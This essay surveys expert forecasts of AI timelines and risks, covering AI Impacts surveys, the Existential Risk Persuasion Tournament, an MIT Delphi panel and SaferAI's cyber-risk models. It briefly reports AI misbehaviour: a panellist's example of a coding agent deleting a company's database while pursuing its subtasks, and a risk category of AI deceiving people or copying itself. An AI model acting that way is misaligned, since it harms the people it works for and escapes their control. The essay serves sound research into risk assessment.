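Researchers in the same period were much more cautious about machines as intelligent as people. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to the forum post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, one person expected machines with adult human intelligence in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years, and 26 in more than 50, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

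Some early AI researchers expected thinking machines within a few years, but this poll doesn't fit the popular story that they all did. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), the mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978 for machines that could design better machines, and by 1970 had moved his estimate to about 1994. The most quoted prediction, that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 magazine article and is attributed to Marvin Minsky, who denied saying it. People who volunteer predictions are probably more optimistic than people approached by a pollster. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of AI's arrival and found that the most common was 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

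### Four surveys without feedback

The longest-running series of surveys began in 2016, and AI Impacts now runs it. The organisers email researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and ask them for estimates once. Respondents don't see anyone else's answers or revise their own, so the result is a simple average, not a Delphi forecast. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report of the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

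In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which they gave such machines a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, and the other half for the probability that the machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 per cent as its headline date. A headline date of 2047 doesn't mean that half the field expects these machines by then. If three researchers give chances of 95, 45 and 10 per cent that the machines will exist by 2047, the average is 50 per cent, but only one of the three thinks it more likely than not.

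The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures appear in the journal version by Korzekwa and co-authors and in the earlier preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, summarises them. In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were taken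 before and after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the movement may come from changes in who answered. The 2016 survey invited authors from two conferences, and 21 per cent replied. The 2024 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 10 per cent replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put the date at 2060. A small group of the 2016 respondents also answered again in that survey, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could easily be chance in such a small sample. Before 2022, there was little sign of researchers' dates moving earlier.

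### Tasks against occupations

The gap between the last two columns of the table is too large to reflect a real difference between the events. Occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The 2023 respondents put it 69 years later, and the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later. This resembles the conjunction error in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, because the respondents gave a higher probability to the more demanding event, high-level machine intelligence.

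The latest survey's organisers said they did not know why the gap was so large, though differences in the definitions and questions might explain part of it. Respondents may think of tests and benchmarks when they read "every task", but of nurses, plumbers and slow-moving employers when they read "every occupation", even though the occupations question is about what machines could do, not what employers will adopt.

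The 2047 figure alone gives a misleading impression of how unsure the field is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the press and other writers had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. Its reanalysis of the 2023 answers, which combined the two questions and used medians instead of means, gave 2073. For occupations alone, the older method gave a 20 per cent chance by 2051 and an 80 per cent chance only by 2843. AI researchers appear to have no settled opinion on the date, so none of these figures represents one.

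A single-round survey probably loses little accuracy by not showing respondents the group's median, but it gives the organiser no chance to follow up on the contradiction. A Delphi organiser would have seen it after the first round and could have asked respondents to explain it, or reworded the question as Gordon and Helmer did. Rewording a repeated survey makes its results harder to compare with earlier years, so AI Impacts has a good reason to keep both versions of the question and report the inconsistency.

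The definition and the sample affect forecasts as much as the choice between tasks and occupations. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll from the early 2010s with a median of 2040, two years sooner than the 2024 survey's answer, despite a decade of rapid progress in between. The earlier poll required machines only to match a typical person in most professions, and its sample was smaller and more enthusiastic. The respondents working specifically on general AI gave the earliest dates.

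Questions about danger have the same problem. In the 2024 survey, researchers were asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. The median in 2023 was 5 per cent. Headlines often mention only extinction, but a respondent may think that people are much likelier to lose control of their future than to die out.

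### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to go beyond such snapshots by having people argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes one group of experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and another of superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next few months or years. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, there were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

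Participants forecast first alone, then in teams with only one kind of forecaster, and then in teams that mixed the two. They read another team's arguments before giving their final answers. The process resembled Delphi in that people revised their estimates over several rounds after seeing others' reasons, but they argued with one another directly, and no organiser chose which arguments to pass on.

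The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading other participants. Accuracy is simple to reward when the answer will be known within a few years, but a correct prediction of human extinction could never be rewarded. For such questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other forecasters' answers. Participants who believe that the others are well informed and honest do best by looking for the truth, because they should expect the others to reach it, while those who believe that the others are biased do best by predicting the bias. A perfect score therefore shows that a participant understood the other forecasters, but not that the forecast was accurate.

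According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' forecasting skill to lead them to agree. In most categories of risk, the two groups still disagreed after four months and a great deal of writing.

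### Why the two groups did not converge

Dalkey's students were guessing almanac figures and had little reason to trust their first answers, but the tournament's participants held firm opinions. The superforecasters could also discount the experts' views because the experts had no record of accurate forecasts, while the experts could argue that a record on elections and wars was no guide to a technology without precedent.

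The groups probably differed before anybody argued. People who think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters did well on short-range questions partly by assuming that dramatic events are rare, which is sound in ordinary years but is little help in judging whether this century will be ordinary.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong an argument would have to be to close the gap. It multiplies a person's existing odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance corresponds to odds of about 1 to 262, and the experts' 3 per cent chance to odds of about 1 to 32. Moving from the first view to the second would therefore take evidence about eight times as likely in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't. Arguments that the participants already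 knew could not do that. A surprising event might, but only if the two groups had expected different things to happen. Both could accept rapid progress in AI and still disagree about whether it would lead to disaster.

The tournament was an imperfect test of argument in general, because its prizes for predicting other people's answers rewarded participants for understanding the opposing view, which they could do without adopting it. The failure to converge may even be a strength of the method, since a panel that stays divided preserves information about how uncertain the question is. But the disagreement is large enough to matter for policy, and a government that averaged the two groups' figures would be using a number that neither group believed.

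### Scoring the near-term questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
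| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same advance in language models drove all four. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Even if the results are counted as one large surprise, the experts' forecasts on AI were clearly better than the superforecasters'.

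Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one of which assumed that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, which agrees with laboratory evidence that most of the gain comes from averaging. The median forecasts were slightly more accurate than assuming no change,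 but no more accurate than extending the trend.

The institute had also hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The experts' better forecasts on AI tests therefore don't show that their 3 per cent estimate of extinction risk was right. They had expected faster progress, but extinction also depends on much else, including whether people keep control of the systems they build.

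### An expert panel that reports every month

The institute's next project repeats its questions more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute compares their answers with those of the general public and skilled forecasters. Repeating the survey can show how opinion responds to news, and others can check the panel's record on its near-term forecasts.

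Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in November 2024. In the first survey waves, 23 per cent of the experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, by the end of 2030. Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to judge how accurate these forecasts are.

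The panel's best-known figure comes from its first report, which gave a 23 per cent probability to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. An expert might answer 23 because they see a 23 per cent chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel agrees. Another might give the same answer while being certain that progress will not be that dramatic and that 23 per cent of the panel will read the mixed evidence as rapid.

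In the panel's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts, though the participants and questions were different.

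The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is less demanding than the AI Impacts definition, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper, yet the panel's date is eight years later than the December 2024 survey's date of 2042. The need to persuade most of the panel may explain some of the difference. The rest is another sign that dates from different surveys can't be compared without reading the questions.

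### Whether experts now expect too little

In the 1960s the usual mistake was to expect technology too soon. Forecasters in the 2020s have underestimated progress on AI tests, but the tournament's participants were still too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured about a thirtieth as much carbon dioxide directly from the air as the superforecasters forecast, and about a sixtieth as much as the experts did.

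Hydrogen plants take years to finance and build, whereas a company can train a larger model in months, so the kind of technology may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the talking typewriter of 1973 mostly required programming and still came three decades late. A better explanation is that by 2022 measured AI performance had been rising steadily as developers used more computing power and data, and people who simply extended that trend would have done better than most participants. The 1973 panel had no comparable trend and had to guess when somebody would solve problems that nobody knew how to approach. Albright found the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list, in which the forecasts about computing did best.

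Experience may also have made experts cautious. Muehlhauser concluded that AI researchers learned from the failures of the 1960s and that they warned younger colleagues against promising too much. Researchers who had heard for decades that AI was twenty years away had reason to distrust trends that showed rapid progress, but in 2022 that distrust was a mistake.

The evidence that the surveys' forecasts are too slow is much weaker for the long-range dates. The date for machines that can do every task moved earlier three times in a row, from 2061 to 2059, then 2047, then 2042, and nobody will know for years whether 2042 is too late. The steady movement is only weak evidence that researchers react too little to news. Unbiased forecasts should move in either direction, but three moves in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time, and most of the change came in a single year. The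 2023 survey also allowed for very fast progress by giving a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2027, though their absence after that year would not show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

Newer results suggest still shorter expectations, though the evidence is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, held from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. But 52.4 per cent thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much lower standard than being able to do every task or every occupation. A poll of this size also can't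 represent the field.

Many of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent. If he does, both groups will again have underestimated the pace of AI progress, although the answer will depend partly on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

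## The 2025 Delphi of 272 experts on AI risks

Most surveys of AI researchers ask each person once, but in late 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used the full Delphi method, with three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. These estimates are averages of widely differing opinions, and "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes.

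### The panel and its three rounds

The 2025 organisers required panellists to have at least two years' work in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Gordon and Helmer set no criteria for expertise in 1964. The 2025 organisers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries. If all 163 qualified, about two-fifths of the panel came through the other two channels. Only nine members said they worked for a leading AI company.

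The first round took place in September 2025. Panellists gave ratings and could add reasons. In October and November they saw the previous round's results and could revise their earlier answers, which were already filled in. The feedback included histograms of the ratings, the written comments without names, and a language model's summary of the comments. This is close to what Rowe and Wright had recommended, because panellists saw everyone's reasons as well as the numbers. It also made it harder for the organisers to slant the feedback, since anyone who distrusted a summary could read the comments below it.

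Some panellists argued with one another through this feedback. After reading in one summary that some experts thought AI had no true goals, a panellist replied that a coding program which deletes a company's database while carrying out its own list of subtasks is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters. Another raised a rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the comments, while others wrote that they stood by their earlier answers.

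Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far the panel moved between rounds, so their paper doesn't show how much, if at all, feedback changed the results. Pre-filling panellists' earlier answers saves them time but probably also encourages them to leave those answers unchanged. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. The reported number of raters for each risk matches the number of people on the full panel who claimed expertise in it, which suggests that the results include the answers of those who left early.

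### One severity scale for 24 risks

The list of risks came from the AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the risks named in existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

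For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, much as RAND's 1964 panellists had divided theirs among future periods. The organisers defined each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
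| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The panel did this under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The organisers kept both descriptions short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledged that panellists may therefore have imagined quite different policies. After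 the CIA's 1971 exercise, by contrast, its organisers had advised future studies to spell out such assumptions.

The organisers chose a five-year horizon because they thought three years would tie people too closely to current AI systems, and ten or fifteen would add much more uncertainty.

To rank the risks, the organisers turned each set of points into an average level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 per cent on negligible harm (level 1), 30 on minor (2), 30 on substantial (3), 15 on severe (4) and 5 on catastrophic (5). Multiplying each share by its level and adding the results gives a score of 2.55. This treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with an even chance of catastrophic or negligible harm scores only 3. Someone who mainly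 wants to avoid the worst outcomes would rank them the other way round.

### The main results

The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe under business as usual, at 21.5 per cent. The category covers AI systems that could cause mass harm by designing weapons, deceiving people or spreading copies of themselves, whether through misuse or by accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and "competitive dynamics" covers companies or states that release unsafe systems because they are racing one another. The table also includes the 17 per cent that PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports for environmental harm.

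| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | Not given | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Under 10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the first four in the table and the risk of inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

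The order at the top means little, because half a point separates the first two risks and their intervals overlap almost completely. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues call the 10 per cent line a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks across it. The count of 18 therefore depends partly on how the scale is defined.

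The statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent even with mitigations is also weakened by its inclusion of harm to AI systems themselves. None of the scale's ten areas covered such harm and panellists interpreted the question differently, so the organisers left this risk out of their charts. One panellist thought it more than 99.999 per cent likely that the risk was nothing.

### What counted as a catastrophe

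IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. Panellists could call an outcome catastrophic if it crossed the threshold in any area, so the warning covers more than the single disaster many readers will picture. The thresholds also differ greatly in severity. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths is equivalent to a loss of more than $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggested that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

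The panellists' comments show how much this mattered. In one comment on fraud and another on cyberattacks, panellists treated the financial threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and argued that losses involving AI already exceeded it. By that measure, today's crime would count as a catastrophe if it simply continued. Another panellist calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A third asked whether the scale measured all harm done with AI or only harm that would not have happened without it.

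One panellist may therefore give 60 per cent with five years of online fraud in mind, and another 5 per cent with an engineered plague in mind, so the average of their answers is not the probability of either event.

The organisers needed one scale to compare 24 very different risks, and they adapted theirs from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They tested it on six experts who thought aloud as they answered. As a result, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, which some risks already exceeded each year, to $100 billion. After the change, a loss of $50 billion fitted no level, and one panellist asked where to put such losses. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

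### What averaging does to the probabilities

RAND's Delphi panels normally reported medians, but this study reported means. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and two put it at 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is (8×5 + 2×60)/10 = 16 per cent. The mean is above the 10 per cent line, although eight of the ten experts are below it.

Forecasters also use a third method, the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying the ten experts' odds together, taking the tenth root and converting back to a probability gives about 9 per cent. The same ten opinions can therefore give 16, 9 or 5 per cent, depending on the method.

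There are good reasons to use the mean. If one of the two camps is right, and each expert is equally likely to belong to it, there is an 80 per cent chance that the correct figure is 5 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 60, so the expected value is again 16. Ignoring the minority would be reckless if they might know something. The means for the five levels also add up to 100 per cent, while the medians may not. If three panellists divide their points among three levels as 60–30–10, 20–60–20 and 10–30–60, the medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70.

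Saeri and colleagues say that panellists disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the mean could be far from the typical expert's view. The published 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities gives a rough idea of how far. It is 9.5 points wide, or about four standard errors, so the standard error is about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of raters (about 120) gives a standard deviation of roughly 26 points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean of 21.5 implies many low answers and a minority of very high ones. A beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 100 per cent) with that mean and standard deviation has a median of about 9 per cent.

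This is only an estimate, because real answers cluster on round numbers. But if the highest-rated risk has a median near 10 per cent, far fewer than 18 risks would probably have medians above 10 per cent. The organisers have published the data, so anyone can check.

On the project's own website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* adds to the confusion by describing the bars on one chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Each expert spread 100 points across all five levels rather than choosing one. Saying that a fifth of experts expect a catastrophe is different from saying that experts on average give it a one-in-five chance. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a similar misreading of the 23 per cent figure.

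### The same disaster under several headings

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is nearly certain because there are 18 risks at 10 per cent each. They did not ask about the combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent.

The risk categories also overlap. The organisers accept that an AI system that helps a terrorist design a virus belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If its developer released it early to beat a rival, and regulators failed to stop this, the resulting deaths could also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure. One panellist described competitive dynamics as "upstream to many of the risks" in five of the seven domains.

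Panellists handled overlap between the risk categories inconsistently. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other risks on the list already captured its consequences. The organisers had assigned each risk in the literature to its single most relevant category, so each appeared only once in the database, but two categories could still describe the same event.

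On the panel's mean ratings, the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely single catastrophe. The ratings set no useful upper limit, because the separate figures add up to well over 100 per cent.

### Volunteers, specialists and co-authors

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to spend three rounds on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Letting panellists rate only their own subjects could add to the problem, since people who study the environmental harm of AI presumably tend to think it serious. The organisers argued that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks, but admitted that their specialists might be less well calibrated. The panel has no track record by which to judge its calibration, a gap Sackman criticised in expert panels half a century earlier.

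One part of the study offers a partial check. All panellists, whatever their subject, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If panellists had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 per cent of them on average. Three of the five most severe risks are also in this list, so their ranking doesn't depend only on specialists. But no risk was among the top three concerns of even 30 per cent of panellists, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this list but twentieth for severity.

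Saeri and colleagues compared their figures with those of forecasting platforms and found them consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, because estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would pass it. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments were much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but they were for events that kill around 800 million people, so they don't show that the panel was wrong.

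The paper has 188 authors. Five ran the study, and the organisers say many of the rest were panellists. If nearly all were, they made up about two-thirds of the panel. Authorship may help keep busy people in the study for three rounds, and it lets them object if the paper misreports their views. But it also gives them a stake in the study's reception, and people who thought its premise alarmist may have been less willing to put their names to it. The organisers collected answers anonymously, published them only in de-identified or combined form, and kept authors with competing interests out of the design and analysis. These safeguards protect against someone adjusting the results, but not against bias in who volunteered.

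The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and two authors list it as their employer. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

### Where the panel agreed

The panel also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. The organisers defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90 per cent of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matching it exactly (the second figure is 50 per cent in an appendix).

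Panellists rated AI users and members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but on 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

Agreement about responsibility is a different kind of result from a forecast. Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but who ought to act depends partly on values. One panellist who rated governments "minimally responsible" for fraud compared them to judges, whom nobody holds responsible for crimes. Panellists were using "responsible" in two senses, to blame for a harm and obliged to act on it, so they could have kept disagreeing indefinitely without disputing any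 fact.

The organisers also argued that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines on dam safety. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, repeated the point in a heading that described the risks as far above standard thresholds. Dam engineers apply such thresholds to estimates based on inspections and past failures, while the panel's figures, according to the paper, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

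The conclusion still depends less on the averaging method than the headline numbers do. The dam guidelines call for action at an annual chance of failure of around 1 in 10,000. A 1 per cent chance over five years is about 1 in 500 a year, twenty times that limit, so most of the panel's estimates would still exceed the limit if divided by ten. An objection that is harder to answer is that a limit meant for a dam whose failure could drown a town may not be right for $100 billion of fraud spread across the world.

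## Expert panels and simulated panels in models of AI cyber risk

The MIT panel judged each risk as a whole, so its ratings don't show whether experts who disagreed about fraud differed over criminals, defences or the size of the losses. Quantitative risk modellers instead ask experts about each component of a risk and calculate the total from the answers. In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, published models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. Nine experts supplied the estimates for one type, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Simulated panels have given probability estimates close to those of human experts, but neither kind of panel has a record of being right about cybercrime.

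### Breaking expected harm into factors

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate the expected yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. As an invented example, if 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year.

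AI could change each factor for a different reason. Easier tools may draw more people into crime, automation may let each group attack more often, and better tools may make each attempt more likely to succeed. An expert who gave only a total would have to weigh these effects all at once, and two experts with different totals would not know which factors they disagreed on. The 1951 panel's hundredfold disagreement about bombs may have combined several smaller disagreements.

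The team splits the chance of success further into steps, such as gaining access to a network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so each expert estimates the chance of a step given success in the one before, and the organisers multiply the results. But narrower questions leave out routes that nobody thought of, whereas an expert answering a broad question may allow for them. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same step, and their combined estimates may then not describe any attack that could happen.

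### Tying the factors to benchmark scores

Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems usually set their safety thresholds by capability. If a system passes a certain test, the company adds specific protections. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and the harm also depends on who uses it and against whom.

The modellers begin with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and estimate each factor from incident reports and other past data. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and can't show whether he would notice the modellers' own unintentional mistakes.

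There is little direct evidence of how much AI changes each factor, so the team asks experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It uses Cybench, 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The organisers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, the experts estimate the factor, assuming that attackers have full use of an AI system and that this is the hardest task it can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten.

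The panel's answers form a table that converts benchmark scores into factors. When a company releases a new system, the organisers can look up its score in the table without calling the panel back. They can also ask the panel about systems that don't exist yet, which is impossible in a trial that compares hackers with and without AI.

The conversion is limited by the benchmarks, neither of which tests how well a system can deceive people, although some of the modelled attacks depend on deception. Ranking the tasks also assumes that a system that can solve a hard task can solve every easier one, but real systems' abilities are more uneven.

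### The IDEA protocol

The team collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi that researchers had already used in environmental risk assessment and political science. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the material and makes private estimates, with reasons.
2. The experts meet to discuss the points on which they disagree.
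3. Each expert makes a second, private set of estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates. Nobody has to agree.

In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between those bounds. An expert might say that a step has a 40 per cent chance of success, that anything from 25 to 60 per cent is plausible, and that they are 80 per cent sure of that range. Having experts choose the bounds before judging their confidence in them is meant to reduce overconfidence. In the more familiar approach, the organiser fixes the confidence at, say, 90 per cent and asks for a matching range, and people tend to give one that is too narrow.

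The meeting differs greatly from RAND's method and makes the protocol more like the nominal group technique. In the 2025 study, superforecasters ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons, which may have limited the influence of confident speakers. The second estimates, like the first, were private.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times, like Kahn's games of solitaire. The resulting spread of possible totals still reflects the experts' disagreements.

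### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the method to study the risk from a group of about ten criminals who extort money from companies with 75 to 250 employees. They approached 43 specialists who had a track record in cybersecurity or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed to participate. They called this a convenience sample.

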